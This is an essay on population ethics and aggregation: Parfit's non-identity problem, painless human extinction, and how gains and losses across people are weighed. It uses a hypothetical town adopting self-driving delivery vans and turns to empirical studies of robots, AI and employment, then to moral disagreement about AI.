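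The book's Risky Policy case applies this thought to nuclear power. A community has to choose between two energy policies, both safe for at least three centuries. One involves burying nuclear waste where there is no risk of an earthquake for the next few centuries. It would also give people a somewhat higher standard of living over the next hundred years, so the community chooses it. Many centuries later the ground has shifted, and an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people. They have lives worth living, but the radiation gives them a disease that has no effects until it kills them at about the age of forty.

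It seems obvious that the community did something terrible to these people. The argument that it did not goes as follows.

1. The choice of policy changes the details of people's lives, including whom they marry and when they conceive their children.
2. If a person's parents had not conceived that person within about a month of the actual date, he or she would never have existed.
3. So, after a few centuries, none of the people living under the risky policy would have existed under the safe one.
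4. A life that is worth living but ends at forty is not worse for the person than never existing.
5. So the risky policy was not worse for the people who died, and it was not worse for anyone else.
6. An outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone.
7. So the outcome of the risky policy was not worse.

The biology in the second step is hard to dispute. Even a slight delay almost always means that a different sperm fertilises the egg, and after a month the egg is different too. The third step follows because once a few children are different, the people they marry and the children they have will also be different, until nobody is left who would have been born either way.

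Tremmel (2018), in *Fact-insensitive thought experiments in climate ethics*, objects that Parfit ignores the "insignificant-causal-factors rejoinder". A late bus or a thunderstorm can also change when a couple conceives, so an energy policy is one of countless small influences on who is born, and it would be absurd for the community to take credit for giving the victims life. But Parfit's argument requires only that the victims would not otherwise have existed, not that the community deserves credit for their lives. That claim is even safer if every late bus changes who is born.

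The fourth step is more plausible than it sounds, because it is about the policy rather than the disease. The disease is bad for a woman who dies of it at forty, since she would have lived longer without it. But without the policy, she would never have existed. Some people think that causing a person to exist can benefit her, and others think it makes no sense to compare her life with never existing. Parfit considers both views defensible, and on either view the policy is not worse for her.

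Someone could still say that the policy harmed her because it led to her being poisoned, whether or not it left her worse off. This fits the way we talk about poison, but it gives up the comparison with what would otherwise have happened, so we need another way to decide which bad effects count as harm. Surgery causes pain, for example, but we don't usually say that a successful operation harmed the patient.

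Parfit rejects the remaining step, the sixth, using a case called Depletion. In this case, a community uses up its resources and lives slightly better for two centuries. For many centuries after that, people are much worse off than the different people who would have lived if the community had conserved its resources. These worse-off people, too, would not otherwise have existed. Parfit thinks that such a great fall in the quality of life must give us some reason not to choose Depletion, even though the choice is worse for nobody. Some writers have accepted that there is no objection to it, a view he finds very implausible.

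### Does it matter that the victims would not have existed?

Parfit's earlier essay *Energy Policy and the Further Future* describes a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of buried nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks and kills thousands of people. We can assume that checking it would not have affected who was born, so these people would have lived on if he had done his job. The technician is plainly guilty of harming them. The deaths in the Risky Policy are just as real, and the question is whether they matter less because those victims would not otherwise have existed.

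Parfit tests this with two medical programmes, only one of which can be funded. In one, doctors test women who are already pregnant and treat a condition that would otherwise give the child a disability. In the other, they test women before they conceive and advise those with a different condition to wait two months for it to pass. Under either programme, 1,000 children a year would be born without the disability rather than with it.

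Cancelling the pregnancy tests would leave 1,000 children a year with disabilities that doctors could have cured. Cancelling the tests before conception would also result in 1,000 disabled children a year, but these children would not have existed if their mothers had waited to conceive. Only the first group would be worse off because of the decision. But the children in the two groups would have equally good lives, and Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile, a position he calls the No-Difference View. He reports that more of the people he knows agree with him than disagree, though this is weak evidence. The opposite view is uncomfortable to defend, since a health minister who preferred the pregnancy tests would have to tell the public that 1,000 disabilities mattered less because of when the mothers conceived.

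People also worry about the argument's effect on public debate. *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* points to the end of Parfit's 1983 essay, where he asks whether we should pretend that a risky policy is against the interests of future people. He did not want anyone to conclude that we can care less about the distant future, and admitted he was tempted to suppress the argument.

### Four ways to object to the policy

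A wide person-affecting principle keeps the idea that morality is about people, but it compares how much good each outcome does for whoever lives in it. A narrow one compares each person's life with the life that same person would otherwise have had. Suppose the earthquake strikes a town of 1,000 people, who die at forty. Under the safe policy, the town would have had 1,000 different people, who would have lived to eighty. No individual has lost forty years, but the safe policy would have given people 80,000 years of life, and the risky one gives them only 40,000.

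Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, defends principles of this kind. They rely on what he calls "existential benefits", the benefits people receive by being brought into existence. These principles face problems when the number of people changes. If the risky policy led to a crowded town of 2,500 people who died at forty, they would live 100,000 years between them, and a principle that counts total benefits would favour the policy. If we compared averages instead, a couple's decision to have a happy child would be judged less favourably because the child's life would be slightly less good than most.

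The victims could also object that everyone has a right not to be killed by someone else's waste, and that the community brought them into a world where it had already ensured this right would not be respected. Parfit answers a similar complaint with a letter to *The Times* from a man whose mother was fourteen when she had him. A politician had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, and the man was furious at the suggestion that it would have been better if he had never been born. Because he was glad to be alive, he could waive any right to a better start in life.

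The answer works better for the letter-writer, who was defending his mother, than for the people in the Risky Policy. A woman dying of radiation at forty might be glad that she had lived and still not forgive the people who buried the waste. Parfit concedes that we can't assume everyone would waive such rights. His better point is that rights don't cover enough cases. In one version of Depletion, later people still live much better than we do, though far less well than others would have done under the alternative policy. It is hard to believe that they have a right to be even richer, so rights can't explain what is wrong with Depletion, even though they can explain what is wrong with poisoning future people.

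Korsgaard approaches the problem by asking whom we owe our duties to. Parents have duties to their children, whoever those children turn out to be, and we have duties to the planet's future inhabitants in the same way. She thinks it perverse to insist that a duty must be owed to a genetically identifiable individual. In *On Having a Good* she concludes that we should not always identify the beneficiaries of an action by their genes.

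Korsgaard imagines two worlds with completely different populations. In one, everybody has enough and lives under a constitutional democracy. In the other, which she calls the Recognizable World, people fight over scarce resources, pollute their rivers and neglect their infrastructure. Nobody lives in both worlds, so neither is better for any particular individual. But if we ask which world we would create if we could, we also have to ask what a creator would owe its creatures. Korsgaard thinks it would owe them as good a world as it could make, so the happier world is better for "whoever gets created". The community in the Risky Policy could reason similarly. When it votes, it doesn't know who will be living in a thousand years, but it knows that somebody will be, and that the safe policy would treat those people better.

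Parfit anticipated this kind of answer and thought it rested on an ambiguity. A general can ensure he is always on the winning side by winning his battles, or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. In the second case, "his side" does well only because the phrase now refers to a different army. Similarly, "the people of the distant future" do better under the safe policy only because different people fit that description.

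Korsgaard can accept this, because her claim is about what we owe to people in a certain relation to us, not what any of them gained. She also accepts an odd consequence of her answer, that neither world is better if nobody chooses between them. So if a natural change in the climate, rather than a policy, led to a sickly population instead of a healthy one, nobody could call that outcome worse. This matters less for technology than for natural events, since people choose which power stations to build.

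The remaining option is to accept impersonal value. Parfit proposes that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. This gives the right answer about the Risky Policy without appealing to victims. It also implies that it would have been better if the letter-writer's mother had waited and had a different child. Parfit thinks the letter-writer could accept this, because it doesn't mean that his life is bad or that he should regret it.

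The proposal doesn't cover outcomes with different numbers of people. Those require a more general principle, which Parfit called Theory X and had not found by the end of *Reasons and Persons*. Impersonal value also doesn't explain how a policy can wrong a particular person. A woman who learns why she is dying will probably think that the community wronged *her*, not just that the world contains less good than it might have. Someone who accepts impersonal value can add a theory of rights to explain her complaint, and most people who take the Risky Policy seriously will probably need both.

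### Painless human extinction

The views differ most when there are no future people. Suppose a device painlessly kills everyone in their sleep tonight. Now suppose instead that a perfect contraceptive becomes so popular that everybody happily decides to have no children. Machines look after the last generation in comfort, and the last person dies of old age after a good life. Humanity goes extinct in both cases, and nobody suffers.

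The device is bad even if we count only the people who exist now, because it takes away the rest of about eight billion lives, even though it does so painlessly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts losses of this kind when he calculates how superintelligence would affect existing people. Someone who believes in rights can also object that the device kills people without their consent. But neither objection applies to the contraceptive, because everyone who exists gets what they want, and people who will never exist have no rights to violate.

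Korsgaard can also say that the device is bad for each person it kills, and for any pets and farm animals that starve afterwards. She would not accept a happier replacement as compensation, because wiping out the Recognizable World and putting a contented population in its place would, she writes, be better for nobody and worse for the many who died early. But her answer to the Risky Policy doesn't help with the contraceptive. That answer relies on a duty to treat "whoever gets created" well, which doesn't apply if we create nobody.

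She might point out that people want things to outlast them, such as their families, languages and unfinished research, and that losing these would be bad for the people who care about them. This would explain why most of us would hate to be part of the last generation. But nobody in the example feels that way, so on her view nothing about how the story ends seems bad. Kraut would have to agree, if everything bad must be bad for someone.

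Wide person-affecting principles can condemn the contraceptive if existence is a benefit, because billions of people might have received that benefit and nobody does. But the benefit also goes unreceived whenever a couple decides not to have a child who would have been happy, so the same principles could condemn that decision too. Piller observes that we think destroying human life is forbidden but do not think creating it is obligatory. He takes this as evidence against treating human life as a good of which more is always better.

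Impersonal value lets us say more about what would be lost. Hurka discusses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's suggestion that it is valuable for someone in the species to understand mathematics, even if this makes nobody's life better. If so, the end of the species would destroy that value, however contented its last members were. Moore, at least in 1903, could have added that the mountains and sunsets would still have a little value. But whether extinction would be bad overall depends on what the future would have contained. If it would have held far more misery than happiness, a person who adds up impersonal good and bad should welcome the contraceptive, and perhaps even the device, although using it might be wrong under a theory of rights.

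One can also value humanity without wanting as many people as possible. Piller cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that we value human life intrinsically but not incrementally. On that view, the end of humanity could be a disaster even though no couple has a duty to have another child. Piller asks in reply why value should add up in some cases and not in others. The question is fair, but we do seem to think this way about other species. People who would mourn the last tiger don't usually believe that a million tigers would be a thousand times better than a thousand.

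## Can benefits to some and harms to others be combined into one verdict?

Most technologies make some living people better off and others worse off. If well-being can be added across people, we can tell whether such a technology is bad overall by subtracting the losses from the gains. If it can't, we need another way to weigh them, or we may have to do without an overall verdict.

### Ninety winners and ten losers

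In a hypothetical town of 100 people, a supermarket replaces its ten delivery drivers with self-driving vans. Groceries become cheaper, and the well-being of each of the 90 customers rises from 50 to 52. The drivers can find only worse jobs, and the well-being of each falls from 20 to 10. We assume for now that a unit of well-being means the same for everyone.

The customers gain 180 units between them and the drivers lose 100, so the town's total rises by 80, from 4,700 to 4,780. Utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of well-being, would therefore favor the vans. If everyone voted in their own interest, the vans would also win a vote by 90 to 10, but the result would be the same if the drivers lost everything they had.

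Economists often start from a stricter standard. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The vans fail this test because they make the drivers worse off. Getting rid of the vans would also fail, because it would make the customers worse off, so the standard doesn't rank the two situations. Glick and Lozada point out in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics* (2021) that court cases always have winners and losers. The same is true of most decisions about technology.

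Prioritarians give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. One simple way to do this is to add up the square roots of people's well-being instead of the well-being itself. Going from 50 to 52 raises the square root by 0.14, while falling from 20 to 10 lowers it by 1.31. The customers' gains then total about 12.6 and the drivers' losses about 13.1, so the vans make things slightly worse. But this depends on how much extra weight we give the worse off. Taking a square root means raising well-being to the power of 0.5. If we use 0.6 instead, the gains total about 22.4 and the losses about 20.5, so the vans make things better. We can't work out which power to use from the prioritarian idea alone.

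We could also use a rule that doesn't add anything up. One looks only at the worst-off people, who fall from 20 to 10. Another compares the strongest complaint on each side. A driver can complain of losing 10 units if the vans come, and a customer can complain of missing out on 2 if they don't.

| Rule | What we compare | Verdict on the vans |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Gains of 180, losses of 100 | Better |
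| Majority | 90 people against 10 | Better |
| Pareto | Whether anyone loses | No ranking |
| Kaldor-Hicks | Whether the winners could compensate the losers | Better |
| Prioritarian, with square roots | Gains of 12.6, losses of 13.1 | Slightly worse |
| Worst-off | 20 before, 10 after | Worse |
| Largest complaint | 10 against 2 | Worse |

The vans come out ahead under the plain sum once there are more than 50 customers, and under the square-root rule once there are at least 94. Under the last two rules, the number of customers does not affect the verdict.

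### Choosing without knowing who you will be

The economist John Harsanyi's argument for adding up well-being doesn't require anyone to experience the total. A man who prefers capitalism because it has made him wealthy is expressing a personal preference. Harsanyi argues in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that the man would be making a moral judgment if he chose between social systems as though he had an equal chance of being anyone in them.

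Suppose a stranger is about to become one of the town's 100 people, chosen at random. Without the vans, she has a 90 percent chance of a life at 50 and a 10 percent chance of a life at 20, for an expected value of 47. With the vans, the expected value is 47.8. If she always picks the option with the higher expected value, she will always pick the one with the higher average, which in a town of fixed size also has the higher total.

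A cautious stranger might still refuse a one-in-ten chance of ending up at 10. Harsanyi would answer that she has misread the numbers, because we learn how much things matter to people from the risks they will take to get them. If a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, then $1,000 matters at least a thousand times as much to him as $5 does. So if people would refuse the gamble on the vans, a fall from 20 to 10 must be a loss of more than ten units, and we should correct the figures before adding them up.

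The philosopher John Rawls objected that this makes the definition of justice depend partly on people's attitudes to gambling, which he thought had no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that the numbers measure how important things are to people, and that choices under risk are only evidence of that importance. This is a good defence if the numbers come from such choices. But we assumed that the drivers' 20 and 10 measure how well their lives go, and numbers based on their choices may differ from these. If so, a fair-minded stranger could accept our figures and still be cautious about risk.

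The argument also relies on comparing one person's well-being with another's, which many economists think we cannot do. Harsanyi holds that the same psychological laws govern everyone, so if I had your biology and history, I would have your tastes. To judge whether a fish-heavy diet is fair to the students in a dormitory, I have to imagine eating it with their tastes, not mine. We often get such comparisons wrong, but we can't avoid making them, even when choosing which friend most needs our time.

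### Putting the worst-off first

Rawls used a similar thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) but drew the opposite conclusion. In his version, people choose the basic principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or position. Rawls thought they should follow the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, because they have no evidence for assigning probabilities. They would then judge institutions by how well the worst-off people do under them, a standard Rawls called the difference principle.

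Harsanyi replies with the example of a New Yorker who is offered a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job, he has to fly there the next day. The worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, which is worse than a poor job, the worst outcome of staying. Maximin therefore requires him to stay, however safe the flight is, and would likewise rule out ever crossing a street.

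This is a strong objection to maximin as a rule for taking risks, but Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insists that this rule and the standard of fairness are "two very different things". We might have other reasons for putting the worst-off first. Harsanyi therefore attacks the standard of fairness too. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. By the difference principle, the drug should go to the cancer patient, who is worse off, but most of us would give it to the other patient.

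The principle is just as extreme in the town. It would require us to reject the vans even if they raised every customer by 20 units and lowered each driver by a tenth of a unit. A prioritarian doesn't have to go this far. She gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, but a large enough benefit to the healthier patient can still count for more. How such weights should treat age and illness is disputed.

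But Rawls did not intend the principle for decisions about individual patients, and probably not for decisions about vans either. It applies to a society's main institutions and to the things people need whatever their goals, such as income, opportunity and freedom. A follower of Rawls would ask whether the town's taxes, schools and unemployment benefits leave its poorest residents as well off as possible. If they do, the town might well allow the vans.

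### The largest complaint

*Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes an example from T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* that shows how Scanlon avoids summing benefits and harms. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. To rescue him, we would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. He won't be injured any further if we wait an hour for the match to finish. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him now, however many people are watching.

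Bertram doubted, perhaps not entirely seriously, that most people would agree. If they do, Scanlon's explanation is that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle permitting it, and that each person can object only on their own behalf. No viewer's objection is nearly as strong as Jones's, and the viewers can't combine theirs. In the town, a driver, whose loss is certain, has the strongest objection. Objections to a risk of loss are harder to compare.

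The drivers have the most to lose and are also the worst off, so we can't tell from the example which of these matters. Suppose the ten losers were instead the richest people in town and fell from 80 to 70. Their complaint is still 10 against 2, so the complaint rule still counts against the vans. The worst-off rule now favors the vans, since the poorest people are the customers, who gain. The prioritarian total also rises, because the customers' gains add about 12.6 to it and the losses subtract only 5.8. It seems doubtful that ten rich people should be able to block a benefit to everyone poorer just because each of the ten would lose more than any one of the others would gain.

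Parfit used a similar strategy against Scanlon. In one of his cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on contractualism, a woman called Blue faces 100 days of pain and many other people face 10 days each. Most of us would help Blue rather than the others. In the next case, everyone faces 100 days, and we can either spare Blue all 100 or spare everyone, including Blue, 10. Blue still has far more at stake than anyone else, but it is hard to believe we should help only her if a million others are in the same position. This suggests that we helped her in the first case because she was so much worse off than the others, not because her complaint was the largest.

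A defender of Scanlon can reply that a complaint is stronger when it comes from someone who is badly off. This deals with the rich losers but not with the million who suffer as much as Blue. The defender could accept the uncomfortable result, or could let people pool their complaints and so give up much of what made the theory distinctive. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang 2024) reports that Scanlon later said he had not believed he had solved the problem.

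### Worse for whom?

A more radical position is that benefits and harms to different people have no sum. *Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977) imagines having enough of a drug to save either David, who needs all of it, or five people who each need a fifth. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek then supposes that the drug belongs to David and that we offer him this reason to give it up. David might ask, "Worse for whom?" Dying would be worse for each of the five, and for David, but there is nobody else for whom the five deaths are five times as bad.

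If all six were strangers, Taurek would flip a coin to give each of them an even chance. He would do the same if there were fifty people on one side. He adds that many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine, so it would be contemptible for them to ask one person to accept a migraine to spare them their headaches.

Taurek would therefore not count the customers' 180 units as a reason to bring in the vans. But his view is not an argument for siding with the drivers either. He writes that he is not arguing for sparing one person simply because that person's pain is greater, and he even thinks a bystander may save one stranger's arm rather than another's life.

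Korsgaard makes the same objection to totals with her example of Adam, Bella and the chocolate, but she still compares what is at stake for each person, which would favour the drivers. She takes from Kant the idea that a thing with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while a person has a dignity that nothing can replace. She argues that if we save three people instead of one simply because there are three, we treat any one of the three as equivalent to the person we let die. She thinks we may owe it to each of them to save their life if we can, but we don't owe it to anyone to save as many lives as possible, except perhaps if we are lifeguards.

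Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answers that a sum of suffering isn't mysterious. A woman might reasonably decide that fifty minor headaches over her lifetime would be worse than one migraine, without thinking that fifty headaches are a migraine. If fifty different people each have one of the headaches, there is about as much suffering as before, and the comparison with the migraine is rougher but still meaningful.

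He also explains David's refusal without denying that benefits and harms to different people can be added together. Most of us think we may give some priority to our own lives, so David may keep his drug. A stranger deciding whom to save can't appeal to this permission, because her own life isn't at stake.

This answers the objection that a total makes no sense, but not the objection that we should not act on it. The philosopher Henning separates these two objections. Taurek denies that the good of several people adds up to a greater good. Scanlon seems to allow that it can, but denies that we must bring about the greater good when somebody has a stronger personal complaint. Parfit himself accepts that how urgent a person's claim is may not match how bad the outcome is. On this view, we could say that the vans make the town better overall and that it would still be wrong to impose them on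 the drivers without paying them anything.

### When many people have equal claims

Refusing to add up different people's benefits and harms is hardest to defend when everyone has the same amount at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lifeguard with time to reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers them. One swimmer is on the first rock and five are on the second. All six would lose the same amount, so if people can complain only on their own behalf, the lifeguard has no more reason to save the five than the one. A flood-warning system that can cover only one of two valleys can create the same choice.

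Some followers of Scanlon think they can justify saving the five without adding up people's claims. With one swimmer on each rock, a coin toss is fair because the two claims balance. If there are four more people on the second rock and the lifeguard still tosses a coin, each of the four can complain that she is acting as if they weren't there. No claims on the other side balance theirs, so she should go to the second rock.

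The argument is attractive, but it only helps when the claims are equal or nearly equal. It doesn't let the claims of the 90 customers outweigh a driver's, because none of them balances his. It also has a problem when the claims are large but slightly unequal. Suppose one person will suffer agony for 100 years unless we let a million people each suffer it for 100 years minus a day. It is hard to believe that one extra day should determine whom we spare.

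Very large numbers are a problem for those who would still toss a coin. When Sanders applies Taurek's reasoning to a choice between saving one person and saving ten billion, the answer is still a coin toss. Consistency is another problem, which Taurek half admits in a footnote on choices involving overlapping groups. Suppose we can save only Ann, both Ann and Ben, or only Carl. If we should toss a coin between Ann and Carl, and also between Carl and the pair, all three options might seem equally good. But saving the pair is clearly better than saving only Ann, because it also saves Ben. Taurek could answer that tossing a coin doesn't mean the options are equally good, only that nobody has a stronger claim. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that his position still leads to inconsistent choices.

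*Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* accepts that numbers count but suggests tossing a coin to decide whether to save a group of 1,000,000 or a group of 1,000,001, since a fair chance for everybody may be worth more than one additional life. When the choice is between one person and five, Parfit thinks the extra lives matter more than a fair chance. He argues that more people "count for more" because each person "counts for one", so saving the larger group doesn't show less concern for the person left behind.

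### What if the winners pay?

So far the drivers have received no compensation. If people could transfer units of well-being, and each of the 90 customers gave up 1.2 of the 2 units they gained, the drivers would receive 108 units in total, or 10.8 each. The customers would end at 50.8 and the drivers at 20.8, so everyone would be 0.8 units better off than before.

Every rule in the table now favours the vans. The change is a Pareto improvement, the square-root total rises by about 6, the worst-off people gain, and nobody has a loss to complain about. Even Korsgaard could approve, because she thinks a society should pursue what is good for each citizen taken separately. People could still disagree about the size of the payment, since any amount between about 1.11 and 2 units would leave nobody worse off. As the payment rises through that range, the surplus shifts from nearly all going to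 the customers to nearly all going to the drivers.

In practice we can only transfer money, and collecting it costs something. But the customers gain 180 units and the drivers need 100, so up to 44 percent of what the customers could pay could be lost in the transfer and the drivers would still get what they need.

The Kaldor-Hicks test requires only that the winners *could* compensate the losers, not that they do. It grew out of a dispute about Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846. The repeal made bread cheaper but harmed landlords. As the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* explains, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that the community's gain exceeded the landlords' losses only if we treat everyone affected as equal in some sense. Lionel Robbins held that economists had no justification for this assumption. Nicholas Kaldor answered in 1939 that they didn't need it, because the repeal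 was worthwhile if the rest of the community would still be better off after fully compensating the landlords.

Kaldor considered it a political question whether the landlords should actually get the money. According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Hicks, who proposed the same test that year, did not recommend always paying the losers but wanted reformers to be more explicit about how they might do it, for example by changing taxes.

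The obvious objection is that compensation a driver could have received but didn't won't help him pay the rent. Defenders of the test sometimes reply that if a country adopts every change that passes it, most people will gain more than they lose overall. This is reasonable if different people lose each time, but much less so if the same badly paid workers keep losing.

The test can also give contradictory verdicts, as the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose Adam gets 2 units of well-being from each apple and 1 from each fish, while Eve gets 1 from each apple and 2 from each fish. At first there are 10 apples and 4 fish. Adam has 2 apples, worth 4 units to him, and Eve has everything else, worth 16 to her. A new technology changes the total to 4 apples and 10 fish. Adam then has 4 apples and 8 fish, worth 16 units to him, and Eve has 2 fish, worth 4 to her.

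Adam could compensate Eve by giving her his 8 fish. He would then have 8 units and she would have 20, so both would be better off than they were at first, and the technology passes the test. Now suppose they consider going back. Eve would gain, and she could compensate Adam by giving him her 8 apples. He would then have 20 units and she would have 8, so both would be better off than they were with the technology, and going back passes the test too.

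Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. The vans meet this stricter standard as long as well-being is a single transferable good, because the drivers would gain only 100 units from getting rid of them and couldn't compensate the customers for their loss of 180. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law notes that a change and its reversal can't both pass when there is just one good, or when relative prices stay the same. A small change to one town's groceries might leave relative prices nearly the same, but a technology that changes what a whole economy produces probably won't.

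### Factory robots and local jobs

Nobody can measure real people's gains and losses in units of well-being, but economists can measure changes in jobs and wages. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) measures how industrial robots affected both in 722 American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. Between 1990 and 2007, robots spread much faster in some industries, especially car making, than in others, so a zone's exposure to robots depended heavily on its existing mix of industries.

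An industry in trouble might buy robots and also cut jobs for other reasons, which would make robots look more harmful than they are. To avoid this error, the two economists predicted each zone's exposure from how quickly the same industries adopted robots in several European countries. They also checked that the most exposed zones were not already following different trends before 1990.

They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of Americans in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. Each robot eliminated about six jobs in the area around it but only about three nationally, partly because cheaper goods helped people in other places. The losses were concentrated and some of the gains were spread thinly, as in the town with the vans. The national figures are less certain than the local ones because comparing zones shows only how much worse one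 did than another. To estimate the effect on the whole country, the economists needed a model of trade between zones.

The effects of robots varied from place to place. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that total employment in Germany did not fall, as new service jobs made up for the lost manufacturing jobs. Many factory workers stayed with their employers and took on different tasks. Young people were affected more because there were fewer factory jobs for them to take.

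### Who gains and loses work through AI?

The evidence on AI also suggests that age and experience matter. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. The least experienced agents improved most. The best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers.

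This is good for a beginner who has a job, but a company whose beginners learn faster may decide that it needs fewer of them. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for such an effect in the payroll records of millions of American workers. Their 2025 paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison accounts for anything that affected a whole company at once, such as a bad year for sales, but not for every other reason companies might have stopped hiring junior programmers in particular.

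Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found much smaller effects in Denmark. Their 2025 paper *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. The two results can be reconciled, because a fall among the youngest workers may not show up in an average over all ages. The Danish surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, when most people used chatbots for help with single tasks rather than giving whole projects to AI agents.

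If young people are losing out mainly because companies don't hire them, compensation is harder to arrange. The supermarket in the imaginary town has a list of the ten drivers it dismissed, but nobody knows which graduates a software company would have hired without AI. In many countries, people who have never had a job also can't claim unemployment insurance.

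## When people disagree about whether AI is bad, can both sides be right?

Whether both sides can be right depends on why they disagree. A graduate whom no software company will hire may say AI is bad, while a support agent who solves more problems with an AI assistant says it is good. They may only be describing how AI affects people like themselves. They may also have different evidence about what AI does, or agree on all its effects but judge them by different moral standards.

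It helps to check first that both sides mean the same thing by "AI". To study how people make sense of AI, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, interviewed 57 AI professionals and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They note that investors can see an algorithm for choosing social media posts as an exciting feature, while parents see it as a threat to mental health. If one person has such an algorithm in mind and another is thinking of software that finds tumours, they are judging different technologies and don't yet disagree.

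### Bad for people like me

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). His main worry about AI is job losses, including his own, and he imagines self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. Suppose he says AI is bad, meaning bad for truck drivers, and a shop owner says it is good, meaning good for shops that pay for deliveries. Both can be right, like the farmers upstream and downstream of a dam.

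We can test whether two people disagree by specifying who AI is good or bad for in each claim. If the shop owner accepts "AI is bad for truck drivers" and Theusch accepts "AI is good for shops", they did not disagree. Either could still be wrong about their own case. For example, the shop may lose customers when local drivers lose their wages.

Many disagreements remain after the test. Theusch might accept that shops will gain and still think the country would be worse off with cheap deliveries and no truckers. The shop owner can't answer this by repeating that her costs have gone down.

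### Bad given the facts, or given the evidence

Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) includes a case about a flooded mine, which he took from the philosopher Donald Regan. A hundred miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and the rescuers don't know which. They can close only one of three floodgates. Gate 1 would save all the miners if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Gate 2 would do the reverse. Gate 3 would save ninety wherever they are.

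If each shaft is equally likely, closing Gate 1 or Gate 2 would save fifty people on average, so the rescuers should close Gate 3. But they know that this is not the best choice given the facts, because one of the other gates would save everybody. Parfit therefore separates several senses of "wrong". An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the relevant facts. It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if it would be wrong assuming that what the evidence gives us good reason to believe is true. The *belief-relative* sense depends on what the person actually believes, however foolish the belief. The mine case shows that the evidence-relative sense has to take account of probabilities, because the rescuers have no more reason to believe that the people are in one shaft than in the other.

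Suppose an engineer later learns that the miners were in shaft A and says that closing Gate 3 was a mistake. The rescuers reply that it was the right decision. Both can be right, because the engineer is judging by the facts and the rescuers by the evidence they had at the time. A historian in 2050 and a regulator in 2026 could disagree about an AI system in the same way.

But two people who make contradictory factual claims can't both be right. Someone who has read only Brynjolfsson's study of young American programmers will probably expect AI to eliminate more jobs than someone who has read only Humlum and Vestergaard's study of Denmark. Both expectations may be reasonable given what each person has read. AI will eliminate a particular number of jobs, though, so at least one of their forecasts will be wrong.

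A disagreement is about evidence rather than moral standards if both people would agree once they had the same information and enough time to think about it. This is hard to establish in practice because people rarely start from the same assumptions. A person who has seen three waves of automation create new jobs will interpret the same payroll figures differently from a person whose town never recovered from one.

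### When people agree about the effects

Two people can agree on everything AI will do and still disagree about whether it is bad, as a utilitarian and a prioritarian might about the supermarket's self-driving vans. More information about the effects won't settle their disagreement, so we need to know what makes a moral standard correct, if anything does.

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, the utilitarian and the prioritarian can't both be right, though both could be wrong, for instance if the two outcomes are equally good. Realism fits how people describe changing their minds. Someone who used to defend child labour and now condemns it will usually say "I was wrong" rather than "my standards used to be different".

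The philosopher David Enoch offers another argument in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). If two friends want to do different things on a Sunday afternoon, the fair solution is to compromise or toss a coin, because neither preference has more authority. But if one of them wants to do something cruel, the other shouldn't toss a coin over it. Enoch concludes that moral judgments aren't just preferences. A relativist can answer that most people's own standards forbid them to compromise about cruelty, which would explain the difference equally well.

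Realists also have to explain how anyone finds out which standard is correct. They often attribute moral disagreement to bias, factual mistakes, or the difficulty of the questions. This is plausible for many disputes, but less plausible when two careful philosophers have argued over aggregation for thirty years.

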